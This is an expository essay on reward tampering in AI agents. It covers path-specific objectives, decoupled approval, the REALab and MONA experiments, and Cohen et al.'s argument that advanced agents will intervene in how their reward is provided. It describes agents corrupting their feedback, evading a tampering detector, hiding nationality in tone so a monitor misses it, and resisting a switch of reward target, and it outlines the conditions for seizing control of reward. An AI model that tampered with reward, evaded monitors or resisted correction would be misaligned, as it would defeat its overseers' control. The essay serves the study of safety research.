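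Several earlier designs differ mainly in their default. Current-reward-function optimization uses a fixed state, and the counterfactual reward function uses a fixed harmless policy as its baseline. Decoupled approval treats the process that generates rewards as delicate, and its default policy is the agent's own, sampled a second time. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that each design is safe only if the variable it protects is stable, and they say earlier work had not acknowledged this assumption.

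### Why experiments cannot supply the numbers

Suppose a recommender shows someone an article, and this determines whether they stay online tonight. Staying online makes a click tomorrow more likely, which is a legitimate effect, but it also changes the person's tastes, which are delicate. To score the article, the agent has to predict whether the person would click tomorrow if they had been online tonight but had the tastes they would have had offline. An experimenter can't observe this combination, because the same person can't be both online and offline tonight.

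In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005) give a criterion for when experiments can determine a path-specific effect. It depends on whether the cause influences some variable along a path the designer kept, and that variable then influences the outcome along both a kept path and a cut one. They call such a variable a recanting witness, because the path-specific effect requires it to pass on one value along the kept path and a different value along the cut one. If there is a recanting witness, no set of experiments can determine the effect. Otherwise experiments are enough, provided that no hidden common causes link the variables.

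Farquhar and colleagues' restatement of this criterion appears to contain a stray negation. As printed, it makes an effect unidentifiable when no such variable exists. Their example fits the original version, and *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) also gives the criterion without the negation.

The example in the 2005 paper is AZT, a harsh AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Suppose researchers want to know how AZT would affect survival if antibiotic use stayed at the level it would have had without AZT. Pneumonia is a recanting witness for this question, because it affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics. The same question about painkillers has an answer, because in this model headaches affect survival only through the painkillers, so one can move the cut back to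 the arrow from AZT to headaches.

Avin and colleagues prove the negative half of their result with two small models that no experiment can tell apart. One can retell the proof with two audiences, each made up of three equal groups:

- In audience A, one group stays online tonight only if it sees news, and the other two only if they see sport.
- In audience B, one group always stays online, one does so only if it sees sport, and one never does.

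The two audiences give identical experimental results but different path-specific answers. In both, sport keeps two thirds of people online and news keeps one third. We assume that people who stay online acquire a taste for the site, and that people click tomorrow if they were online or have the taste, and otherwise with probability one half. The path-specific question is how many people would click if they had seen news but had the tastes that sport would have given them. In audience A, everyone stays online under exactly one of the two conditions, so everyone clicks. In audience B, only half of the people who never stay online click, while everyone else does, so five sixths of the audience clicks.

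A researcher can always get a number by adding an assumption. Assuming that people's responses to news and to sport are independent gives eight ninths, which is wrong for both audiences. The statistical literature has not removed the need for such assumptions. *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) identifies its effect partly by assuming that certain variables are independent across counterfactual worlds, and *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) still describes effects that involve a recanting witness as generally non-identifiable without stronger assumptions about how the data arose.

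For an agent that acts over several steps, a recanting witness is almost unavoidable. The robust state at the next step, S₁, affects later rewards directly and affects the later delicate state, so it lies on both a kept path and a cut one. With only one step, the problem disappears because the only cut arrow starts at the action. It also disappears in linear models. In a simulator, it disappears because one can replay the same person with the same random numbers under both conditions, but the simulator gives the right answer only if its causal structure matches the world's.

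The cruder defaults avoid some of the difficulty. Holding a delicate variable at a constant is an ordinary intervention, and an experiment could measure its effect if the experimenter could hold the variable there, but nobody can do this with users' opinions. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, points to work in which Carroll and others infer opinions from gradual shifts in behaviour over long interactions, under assumptions Carey considers natural.

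### Wrong numbers and wrong arrows

Farquhar and colleagues accept that their estimates of Z(ā) will sometimes be inaccurate, but say that all three still remove the incentive to control the delicate state. This is correct within the diagram, because if the imputed value does not depend on the action, the agent cannot raise its score by changing the real value, however bad the estimate is.

They illustrate the method with a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by the time the agent arrives. The short way gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing on it and the agent can't walk through them. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself but clears the short way.

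The standard agent barges and takes the short way, for a return of 10. To measure the harm, Farquhar and colleagues calculate an "oracle" return that subtracts 11 for barging, which gives the standard agent −1. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and scores its plans with the person held on the path. Barging achieves nothing under this scoring, so the agent goes the long way and gets 1 on both measures. The agent can still respond to events. When the researchers made it act at random one time in ten, it sometimes barged by accident and then used the open path, which raised its average return to 1.43 and lowered its oracle return to 0.9.

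A bad default would make this agent perform poorly, but not dangerously. Suppose each step slightly reduces the agent's reward, and the designer wrongly imputes that the person is already in the river. The agent keeps trying the short way and failing to get through. It has no reason to barge, because there is nobody on the path in its simulation.

The designer may instead get the graph wrong. In a slightly different version of the game, the payoff of the short way depends on a variable called "way clear", which might be the reading of a light beam across the path. The designer marks the person's position as delicate but classifies "way clear" as robust state, since whether a path is open looks like something an agent ought to use. In the designer's model, barging directly moves the person to the river and directly sets "way clear" to true.

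The agent evaluates the plan of barging and then taking the short way. The simulation holds the person in place, as the method requires, but lets barging set "way clear" to true. This creates an impossible scene in which someone is standing on a clear path. In that scene the short way yields 10 and the long way still yields 1, so the agent barges. In the real world the person ends up in the river, and the oracle return is −1, the same as for the standard agent.

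The proposition still holds, because the edited diagram contains no path from the action to the person's position, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that position. The agent barges to change the variable "way clear". Carey and colleagues warned in 2020 that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable serves as its proxy. Their example was a recommender scored on clicks predicted from users' original opinions. If the predictor has learned from people whose opinions were shifting as they read, its predictions already include the effect the designer meant to exclude. They suggest training the predictor on users who each saw only one post.

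In the barging game, the designer drew an arrow from barging to "way clear" and left out the one from the person's position to "way clear". This was a mistake because the light beam responds to whoever is standing in it, so barging affects "way clear" through the person's position. With the correct arrow, holding the person's position fixed would also have kept the way blocked, and the agent would have taken the long way. A learned model could easily contain the same error. If the person in the training data leaves the path only when the agent barges, a model with the wrong arrow predicts that data as well as a model with the right one.

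In this game, even a small probability on the wrong arrow is enough to make the agent barge. Suppose the agent's model gives a probability q that barging will clear the way while the person stays put. If the way stays blocked, the agent can still go round, so it values barging at 10q + (1 − q) = 1 + 9q. This is more than the 1 it gets from the long way whenever q is above zero. If barging reduced the agent's reward by 0.09, the agent would still barge if q were above one per cent. The method itself provides no safety margin against such errors, though how much damage they can do in general is a separate question.

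The designer can fix this game by marking "way clear" as delicate too. The simulation then keeps the way blocked, and the agent goes round. But a person's position affects many other variables, such as the camera image and the sound of a splash, and a capable model may use any of them to predict whether the path is open. Farquhar and colleagues list graph discovery among the unsolved problems of their method, because in real settings it is unclear how to divide the world into variables. They describe deciding what counts as delicate as a complicated ethical decision. The designer also has to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is hard when it consists of somebody's beliefs.

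### Cutting too much

A designer who worries about proxies may mark everything near the person as delicate, which produces the opposite error. Suppose the agent can also ask the person to step aside, and the person would be glad to. Because position is delicate, the simulation keeps the person on the path whatever the agent says. Asking looks useless, so the agent goes the long way and gets 1, when it could have got 10 without harming anyone.

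The designer could draw a finer diagram that separates being pushed from choosing to move, and cut only the path through pushing. The agent would then have a reason to ask the person to move, but also to influence their choice by other means, including threats, so the designer would have to divide the path through choice as well.

The recommender raises the same difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues treat users' tastes as delicate but their loyalty to the site as robust, because they see nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service. If they had treated loyalty as delicate too, the recommender would have gained nothing by keeping its users. If every variable between action and reward is delicate, all actions get the same score, so the objective cannot guide the agent.

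The agent's return does not help much in telling these cases apart. The agent that correctly refuses to barge gets a return of 1, and so does the agent that needlessly refuses to ask. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a low return is not a mistake here, because they assume the reward function leaves out something they care about. A designer who restores paths until the return recovers may well restore the harmful one, since barging and asking both bring the return back to 10.

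### A correct graph and drifting tastes

Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on Krueger, Maharaj and Leike's recommender simulation, which has ten types of user and ten types of article. A population of small neural networks chooses articles, earns a reward of 1 for each click and learns from the results. Users who click visit more often, and users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, the program replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection favors networks that have made their users predictable, so the researchers applied the path-specific objective to the score that decides which networks survive.

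They tried all three defaults. The fixed state kept users' tastes as they were at the start. The policy baseline simulated the tastes users would have developed if they had seen articles at random. The state baseline assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step. Over 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in tastes by similar amounts compared with ordinary selection, though the policy baseline slowed it marginally more. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, loyalty changed at about the same rate as before, and the extra computation added less than 15 per cent to the training time.

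None of the defaults stopped the drift. Even a policy that picked articles at random caused some, because in this simulation people come to like what they see. Drift is faster when users see the same topic often, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the topics they click on. Drift also rose with accuracy under an alternative remedy, which moves the networks between groups of users. This slowed learning at first and so reduced drift, but later it made the networks more accurate and the drift grew.

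An omitted path cannot explain this result, since the researchers had the simulator's code and knew every arrow in the causal graph. The graph was correct and the method removed the incentive it was meant to remove, but users' tastes were not stable. This is strong evidence that the two requirements are separate, though we can infer little about real people from it, because the simulation assumes that exposure increases interest and sets the rate at which it does. The researchers reported an oracle return for barging but could not report one here, because they did not know what good behaviour towards users' preferences would be.

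A single counterexample can show that a variable is unstable, but nobody has a general way to prove that a variable is stable. Farquhar and colleagues call stability contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. They suggest that assuming stability may be reasonable for systems that designers can isolate, such as an implemented reward function, and for those that already withstand competing pressures, such as political preferences.

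### Side effects that track the objective

A path-specific objective can have worse side effects than a random policy. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting content, judged by the user's present views, is also radicalizing. A path-specific recommender scores each article by those views, so it picks that content. It radicalizes the user more reliably than a random policy would, even though its objective doesn't reward radicalization.

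Carey defines this pattern formally. An agent has an impact incentive on a variable W, relative to some baseline policy, if every optimal policy moves W more than a chosen distance from the value it would have had under the baseline. A diagram permits such an incentive if and only if the decision has a directed path to W and a directed path to some utility node. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, an impact incentive does not require a path from W to utility.

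A path-specific objective removes the agent's benefit from changing the delicate variable but not its physical ability to change it. The recommender's choice of article still affects both users' real opinions and the hypothetical clicks that make up the score, so the diagram still permits an impact incentive on opinions. The same is true of the person's position in the altered barging game, where barging moves the person and also leads to the reward, and every optimal policy puts the person in the river.

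Designers who want to limit the impact itself can add a penalty for moving W away from its baseline value. This makes W part of the utility, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive to keep W at that value. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Ward, Everitt and colleagues write that impact measures like this penalty "try not to influence", while path-specific objectives "don't try to influence". A recommender with the penalty may try to stop its users from developing new interests. A path-specific recommender will not try to do this, but it also does nothing to prevent echo chambers.

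Carey recommends a path-specific objective when the worry is that the agent itself will manipulate people, and an impact measure when the designer can clearly specify how the variable should behave, for example because the recommender is supposed to shield users from extremist content that others produce. Designers lack such a specification for a subtle variable. However, impact measures have the practical advantage that a designer can define the penalty on the overall distribution of W under each policy instead of on its value for each person, and experiments can measure those distributions without knowledge of counterfactual worlds.

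Carey also shows that whether an effect counts as a goal or a side effect can depend on where the modeller draws the agent's boundary, much as in the earlier case of actor-critic training. In an example he credits to Paul Christiano, a diagram permits an instrumental control incentive on the next state if it treats a whole Q-learner as the agent, but not if it treats only the value-maximizing component as the agent. In the second diagram, the effect on that state is a side effect.

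Both diagrams describe the same physical system, and Carey notes that the system's harmful influence on the next state may be just as finely tuned to the objective under either one. A clean diagram of the value-maximizing component would therefore not be a reason to trust the system. He suggests that more basic assumptions about causal mechanisms might settle which variables are really decisions, but adds that the answer would still depend on which variables the modeller counts as mechanisms.

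## Decoupled approval when corruption depends on the question asked

An agent with a path-specific objective has to predict how delicate variables would have developed under some other action. Decoupled approval, which can be seen as a path-specific objective with the agent's own policy as the default, avoids this prediction. The agent carries out one action and asks a supervisor to rate another, and only the rated action enters the training update. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proves that certain kinds of tampering then have no effect on the average update.

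### Feedback that the agent can corrupt

The proof uses a corrupt-feedback Markov decision process, which adds an unreliable feedback channel to the usual states, actions and rewards. At step t the agent is in state Sₜ, takes an action Aₜ and sends the supervisor a query Kₜ. The supervisor's true feedback is δ(Sₜ, Kₜ), but the agent receives

observed feedback = c(Sₜ₊₁, Kₜ, δ(Sₜ, Kₜ))

The corruption function c depends on the next state, so the agent's action can affect it. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) gives the example of an automated personal assistant. The state includes the user's state of mind, and the corruption is the difference between the preferences the user reports and the ones they would have had without manipulation.

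In decoupled approval, the query is an action, and the supervisor gives a numerical rating of how good that action would be in the current state, including its long-term consequences. Because the rating already accounts for the future, training can be myopic, meaning that it uses only each action's own rating and ignores all later ones. The theory assumes that the supervisor knows the environment well enough to rate accurately.

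No algorithm can learn under every possible corruption function. For instance, if the channel replaces every rating with the same constant, the ratings contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore consider corruptions that add a fixed amount c_s to the rating in each state s, regardless of the query. One example is a button that adds 10 to any score the supervisor enters.

Such a button is enough to mislead an ordinary approval-trained agent, which always asks about the action it is taking. Pressing the button raises that action's rating, so the agent learns to press it if the bonus outweighs the lost approval. A supervisor could prevent this by rating every proposed action before the agent carries it out, because an action can't corrupt a rating that already exists. But the agent would have to wait for a human at every step. Decoupled approval is meant to give similar protection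 while letting the supervisor answer later.

### How the corruption cancels

Let π(k | s) be the probability that the agent's policy, with parameters θ, assigns to action k in state s. The policy-gradient version of the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Draw an action a from the policy and, independently, a query k from the same policy.
2. Carry out a, which leads to a new state s′, and receive the observed rating of k.
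3. Change θ by α × (observed rating) × ∇ log π(k | s), where α is the learning rate.

The term ∇ log π(k | s), known as the score, is the direction in which θ must move to make k more probable. The update makes highly rated queries more likely and does not mention a, although a helps to determine s′ and therefore the corruption. The expected update, leaving out α, is:

E[(δ(s, k) + c_s′) ∇ log π(k | s)]

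= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′ ∇ log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c_s′] × E[∇ log π(k | s)]

= E[δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s)]

The third line uses the independence of k and c_s′ to split the average of the product c_s′ ∇ log π(k | s) into a product of averages. This requires both that the program draws a and k independently and that the size of the corruption does not depend on k. The fourth line follows because the score, ∇ log π(k | s), always averages to zero. Weighting it by π(k | s) and summing over k gives the gradient of the total probability, which is zero because the total is always 1.

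The average update is therefore the same as with a perfectly secure channel. The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering or give it a low rating, and the designer doesn't need to know how large the corruption is. Corruption still adds noise to individual updates. The result also concerns only the direction of training, and Uesato and colleagues prove convergence to the best policy only under conditions that neural networks generally do not meet.

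### Restoring the arrow from query to corruption

The designer controls how the program draws the action a and the query k, but the environment determines whether corruption depends on the query. In a causal diagram of one step, the action affects the next state, which affects the corruption, while the query affects the true approval. Corruption and true approval together determine the observed rating. The proof assumes there is no arrow from the query to the corruption.

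Suppose an agent can either work or tamper, and the supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for tampering. The agent tampers with probability p. Tampering adds 5 to the observed rating, but only when the query is also about tampering. A query about working always gets a rating of 1. A query about tampering gets 5 if the agent is tampering at the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of 5p. The table compares this with two other setups.

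| Set-up | Expected rating of working | Expected rating of tampering | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent asks about the action it takes | 1 | 5 | Always reinforces tampering |
| Decoupled, and tampering adds 5 to every rating | 1 + 5p | 5p | Always reduces tampering |
| Decoupled, and tampering adds 5 only to ratings of tampering | 1 | 5p | Reduces tampering if p is below 0.2, reinforces it if p is above 0.2 |

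If θ is the log-odds of tampering, the average update in the last row is α p(1 − p)(5p − 1). This is zero at p = 0.2, but training amplifies any small departure from that point. An agent that starts at p = 0.1 will on average learn to work, while one that starts at p = 0.5 will learn to tamper, even though the program always draws its actions and queries independently.

More generally, if the true approvals differ by g and the selective bonus is b, the threshold is g/b. With a bonus of 100 instead of 5, training reinforces tampering in any agent that tampers more than one time in a hundred. Exploration can keep an agent above the threshold permanently. If the agent chooses between the two actions at random on one step in ten, p cannot fall below 0.05. Any bonus above 20 then causes training to reinforce tampering, whatever the agent has learned.

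The part of the corruption that is the same for all queries still cancels, so only differences between queries matter. Tampering that lowers the ratings of working by 5 would have the same threshold of 0.2. Interference with the question itself can also create a difference. If tampering swaps the two possible queries on their way to the supervisor, working earns 1 − p on average and tampering earns p, so the threshold is one half.

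Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if taking it raises the ratings of queries about that action. They say their assumption is probably too strong for many real settings. They suggest that a guarantee might still hold with high probability if the agent is sufficiently unlikely to choose such actions, but leave the proof to future work. The example supports this suggestion, but it also shows that how unlikely these actions must be depends on the size of the bonus, which the original theorem did not require the designer to know.

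Selective corruption is probably common when the supervisor is a person. Kumar and colleagues describe an assistant that makes its user dependent on addictive games, and another that persuades users that the services easiest to automate are the most important. Either assistant would raise the ratings of particular actions. A display fault could plausibly add the same amount to every score, but persuasion usually raises some scores more than others.

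### Experiments with movable blocks

To study tampering in practice, Kumar and colleagues built REALab, a simulator in which an agent moves through three-dimensional rooms and collects apples. All feedback to the agent passes through registers, physical objects that the agent can push, carry or throw, so there is no protected reward channel. The main type of register stores a number as the distance between two blocks, a base and an offset. If the agent moves the offset block, it corrupts only the next reading, because the simulator then puts that block back. Moving the base block corrupts every later reading, because the simulator keeps placing the offset block relative to where the base used to be.

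Uesato and colleagues ran their main comparison on a task called Unlock Door. Small apples are worth 1 point each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The agent can open the door by standing on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should gather the small ones first. In place of a human supervisor, the researchers used a neural network that had learned to rate actions from the true rewards, with no special penalty for tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

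| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with secure access to the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |
| Standard, with rewards sent through registers | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval of the action taken | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning without its correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
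| Policy gradient from approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent in the top row has nothing to gain by moving the registers, so its 6 per cent tampering rate is roughly the rate of accidents, and decoupled policy gradient matched it. Most of the improvement over standard training came from the switch to myopic approval rather than from decoupling. The approval-trained agents that were not decoupled gathered apples as intended until their route brought them close to a register, and then picked it up. Decoupling reduced this tampering but made little difference to the policy-gradient agent's return. Each figure averages only two training runs. The researchers report that, for these agents, tampering rates varied by less than 3 per cent between runs and returns by less than 1, so the fall in tampering from 18 to 6 per cent is more informative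 than the rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7.

The penalty for detected tampering failed because an agent could learn to evade the detector. In nearly every episode, the detector caught an agent that had never trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes.

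On another task, Seek-Avoid, every approval-trained agent tampered in 3 per cent of episodes or fewer, with or without decoupling. This may be because the network supplying the ratings had learned to rate tampering low in that task. Uesato and colleagues also generated 1,000 small random problems with ten states and four actions, and with corruptions larger than the rewards. Decoupled policy gradient achieved at least 80 per cent of the approver's true return in all of these problems, while the version whose queries were about the action taken did so in 35 per cent of them.

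These experiments do not test the worrying kind of query dependence. Uesato and colleagues note that REALab does not strictly satisfy their assumption, so their success there suggests some tolerance for violations. But Kumar and colleagues say that the block registers cannot permanently raise feedback for specific actions alone. The registers also have little to do with the task. The agents could gather apples without learning that the blocks move, and when the researchers placed the registers too far away, the agents did not explore enough to discover tampering. An agent whose task is to talk to a human supervisor would find the supervisor harder to avoid. Kumar and colleagues therefore regard a failure in REALab as a strong warning, but say that a method that succeeds there may still fail in the real world.

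### Correlation without a causal path

The Q-learning variant, which usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, can fail even when the corruption is the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues tested it on a problem with two actions, where the supervisor's approval was 1 for the desired action and 0 for the corrupting one. Taking the corrupting action added 10 to whatever rating the agent received at that step. The desired action's expected rating was exactly 1 higher at every step, but without a correction for how often the agent asked about each action, its estimates favoured the corrupting action almost all the time.

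A made-up case with two equally long periods of training shows how this can happen. In the first period, the agent tampers 90 per cent of the time, so the average corruption is 9, and queries earn 10 if they are about the desired action and 9 if they are about the corrupting one. In the second, it tampers 10 per cent of the time, and the same queries earn 2 and 1. The agent draws its queries from the same policy as its actions, so it asks about tampering mostly in the first period, when all ratings are high. Over both periods, the corrupting action earns an average of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 and the desired action earns 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, even though the desired action earned more in each period.

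The correction, called importance sampling, divides the size of each update by the probability of asking the question that produced it. Each period then counts equally for both actions, and the averages become 6 for the desired action and 5 for the corrupting one. Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates. In 98 of the runs with the correction, the estimates favoured the desired action more than 80 per cent of the time. This happened in 15 runs without the correction, and in none when the agent asked about the action it took.

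In this example, the query and the corruption are correlated over training because both depend on the changing policy, even though the query does not influence the corruption. A causal diagram of one step would not have revealed this problem, even with every arrow correct.

### Present actions and later updates

A diagram of a single step leaves out the supervisor's history. A real supervisor may remember what the agent did and judge differently afterwards, so the agent's present actions can affect later training updates. If the change in judgment adds the same amount to all later ratings, it still cancels out. If it affects some ratings more than others, it does more damage the longer it lasts.

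Suppose that in the example of working and tampering, the first act of tampering permanently convinces the supervisor that tampering is worth 5. The expected ratings are then 1 for working and 5 for tampering whatever the agent does next, so training reinforces tampering even if it has become rare. An agent that tampers one time in a hundred has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. The myopic objective gives the agent no reason to seek this change in the supervisor, because an action gets no credit for later ratings, so the change happens as a side effect.

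An outer training loop can turn such delayed benefits into something the system optimizes. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike demonstrated this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's current reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. A myopic learner should therefore defect, and simple policy-gradient learners that ignored future rewards almost always did.

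The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which periodically replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, as in the recommender simulation. Each learner remained myopic, and the reward function did not change. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often cooperated. Krueger and colleagues describe the incentive to cooperate as "hidden" from the myopic learners and "revealed" by the outer loop. When they replaced the population method with an ordinary policy-gradient optimizer that maximized total reward over several steps, cooperation appeared again, but it disappeared when the optimizer maximized reward over only one step.

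Population-based training could produce cooperation even when it replaced learners after every step. Krueger and colleagues again explain this by correlation. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so it receives the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Q-learning with no outer loop made a similar mistake in 10 of 30 runs, but only from starting conditions the researchers had chosen to make this possible.

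An outer loop can undo decoupled approval's cancellation even when corruption is uniform. If tampering adds 5 to every rating, a learner that tampers with probability p has an average true approval of 1 − p but an average observed rating of (1 − p) + 5p = 1 + 4p. Learners with p = 0.01 and p = 0.10 therefore have average observed ratings of 1.04 and 1.40, but average true approvals of 0.99 and 0.90. Ordinary decoupled updates would reduce tampering in both, but an outer loop that ranks them by observed rating copies the one that tampers more. The corruption cancelled in the proof because the algorithm multiplied each rating by the score, whereas this ranking uses the raw ratings. A developer who runs several experiments and keeps the one with the highest observed approval is doing the same selection by hand.

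Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which rotates the learners. It failed to stop the drift in the recommender simulation, but in most versions of the game it reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, because each learner's investments benefited the next learner. It would not help in the example above, because the tampering learner inflates its own rating at the same step, before it moves on. A safer outer loop would compare learners using ratings that their actions can't affect.

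### Approval that depends on outcomes

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) combines myopic training with approval for language-model agents. The agent maximizes the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. Unlike in decoupled approval, the overseer rates the action the agent actually takes. The protection comes from requiring that the rating not depend on what the action turns out to cause.

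Under this rule, no directed path leads from the agent's action through later states to its objective. Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical criterion to show that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states and rewards in the episode. The agent still has an incentive to influence its present approval, so it may gain from an action that immediately misleads the overseer.

In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. A model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning encoded nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant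 than for a Welsh one. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not catch this. A model trained with MONA on the same feedback made decisions that did not depend on nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues then based approval of the summary on a loan decision made by a frozen model, rather than on a prediction. They describe this approach as "conceptually related to decoupled approval". The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because the frozen model responded to it. The experiment shows that an agent can learn this behaviour when a designer restores the path from an action through its consequences to its approval, even if the agent's own future behaviour plays no part. It does not test Uesato and colleagues' algorithm, which draws a separate query.

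Many cases fall between a pure prediction and a full trial run. For instance, an overseer might consult a prediction market, and Farquhar and colleagues warn that traders could notice the hidden signal and raise their forecasts without telling anyone why. They also concede that MONA does not rule out multi-step exploits, because an agent may take the first step of one by accident if that step looks good in itself. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for exploits.

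Their theorem covers states and rewards within one episode, but an overseer may keep learning between episodes. Suppose the overseer in the loan experiment reviews past results, notices that summaries with a certain tone lead to better decisions, and starts to approve of that tone. Each update would still be myopic, but the outcomes of the agent's earlier actions would have influenced the approval it received later. If the rule against outcome-based approval applied to a whole training run, the overseer could not learn from the agent's record, which is the most obvious way to get better at predicting what works.

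## Finding the reward or feedback node inside a learned world model

The proofs for these designs refer to nodes in a diagram, such as the reward parameters, a person's position or the supervisor's rating. A designer who draws the diagram by hand knows which node is which, but a learned world model has no labels. It may be a neural network whose internal state is thousands of numbers, and nothing in its training requires any of them to correspond to "the camera" or "what the supervisor thinks". Holding the reward function fixed or declaring a variable delicate requires first finding it in the model. Researchers call this problem ontology identification, where a model's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to describe the world.

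The problem is difficult mainly because two variables can agree in all the data anyone has collected and still come apart later.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

In a hypothetical example, a designer wants a diamond to be in the goal area. The intended reward is S, which is 1 if a diamond is there and 0 if not. A second variable, O, is 1 if a camera shows a diamond there and 0 if not. O equals S unless something interferes with the camera. At each step a program copies O into a register, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

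Suppose the agent trains for 1,000 steps and never touches the camera. Since S and O were equal at every step, the hypotheses "reward follows S" and "reward follows O" give each recorded reward the same probability. This remains true if the register is unreliable. If it garbles one reading in twenty, both hypotheses give a correct reading a probability of 0.95 and a garbled one 0.05. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over the other, stays at 1 however long the agent trains without touching the camera. An agent that started with odds of three to one in favour of O will end with the same odds.

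The choice between the two rules therefore depends on the prior. Many learning methods favor shorter descriptions, and in the standard mathematical version each bit saved doubles a rule's odds. If the rule that uses O is ten bits shorter than the rule that uses S, the odds are 1,024 to 1 for O. It is hard to guess which rule would be shorter in a real system. The camera reading arrives as raw input, while the agent has to infer S. But a model that predicts the camera well probably has to track the diamond anyway, so a rule that refers to S might need only a few extra bits.

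More exploration can make matters worse. Suppose the agent tapes a photograph of a diamond over the lens while the goal area is empty. Then S is 0, but O and the recorded reward are both 1. This outcome has a probability of 0.95 if reward follows O and 0.05 if reward follows S, so the odds move by a factor of 19 towards O. The agent has learned that the register copies the camera, which is true but isn't what the designer wanted it to learn.

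The designer could stage the same event and enter a reward of 0 by hand, which would shift the odds towards S by a factor of 19. But a third hypothesis, that reward follows whatever number ends up in the register, would correctly predict that 0 and any other reward the designer could enter.

### What the designs do with the wrong variable

Suppose an episode lasts ten steps. Fetching the diamond takes four, which leaves six steps with the diamond in place. Taping up the photograph takes one, which leaves nine steps in which the camera shows a diamond. If the designer, or an automatic procedure, has identified O as the thing to reward, the outcome depends on which other variables the agent holds at their default values while it plans:

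| Held at its default | Score for fetching the diamond | Score for taping up the photograph | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward parameters | 6 | 9 | The agent tapes up the photograph |
| The camera reading O | 0 | 0 | The score gives no guidance |
| The state of the lens | 6 | 0 | The agent fetches the diamond |

In the top row, current-reward-function optimization, the agent leaves its reward function alone and uses it to score a future full of false readings. The other rows are path-specific objectives. A designer who wants to protect "the sensor" might mark O as delicate, but that cuts the only path by which real diamonds lead to reward. Marking the state of the lens as delicate gives the right result even though the agent still scores O, because O follows S in any simulation where the lens stays clear. But the lens was clear throughout training, so nothing in that data would have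 trained the model to represent the lens's state.

A wrong choice may also be hard to undo. Suppose the designer notices the mistake at the start and wants to switch the reward from O to S. A TI-considering agent, which takes changes of goal into account when it plans, expects a score of 9 if it prevents the switch and 6 if it allows the switch and its later selves fetch the diamond. It would sacrifice up to 3 units of reward to keep the wrong variable. A TI-ignoring agent would not resist the switch, but it would start on the photograph unless the switch came first.

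Decoupled approval avoids the search because its algorithm never looks up a reward node in a learned model. The same problem can still arise in the supervisor. Uesato and colleagues used a neural network to rate actions in their main experiments. If such a network had learned to rate actions by their effect on O, it would rate taping up the photograph at 9 and fetching the diamond at 6, whatever the agent was doing at the time. Drawing the query separately from the action cancels corruption of the ratings on their way to the agent, but it doesn't correct ratings that were already wrong when the supervisor gave them.

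### Near and distant causes of reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) base a general argument on this ambiguity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. They conclude that an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes can never separate the message from what the message refers to. When people send a large reward because something in the world satisfies them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward satisfied them. As they put it, "no observation can refute that". In the example, S is a distant cause of reward, while O and the register are nearer ones.

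The argument has six assumptions, which in outline are:

- The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its environment, so the near hypothesis will occur to it.
- It understands what information costs and what it is worth, and plans rationally under uncertainty.
- It has no strong initial bias towards the distant hypothesis.
- It can test the hypotheses against each other cheaply.
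- It has a rich enough set of actions that some plan for taking control of the reward is probably available, unless there is a theoretical reason why none could be.
- It can usually beat less capable opponents who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

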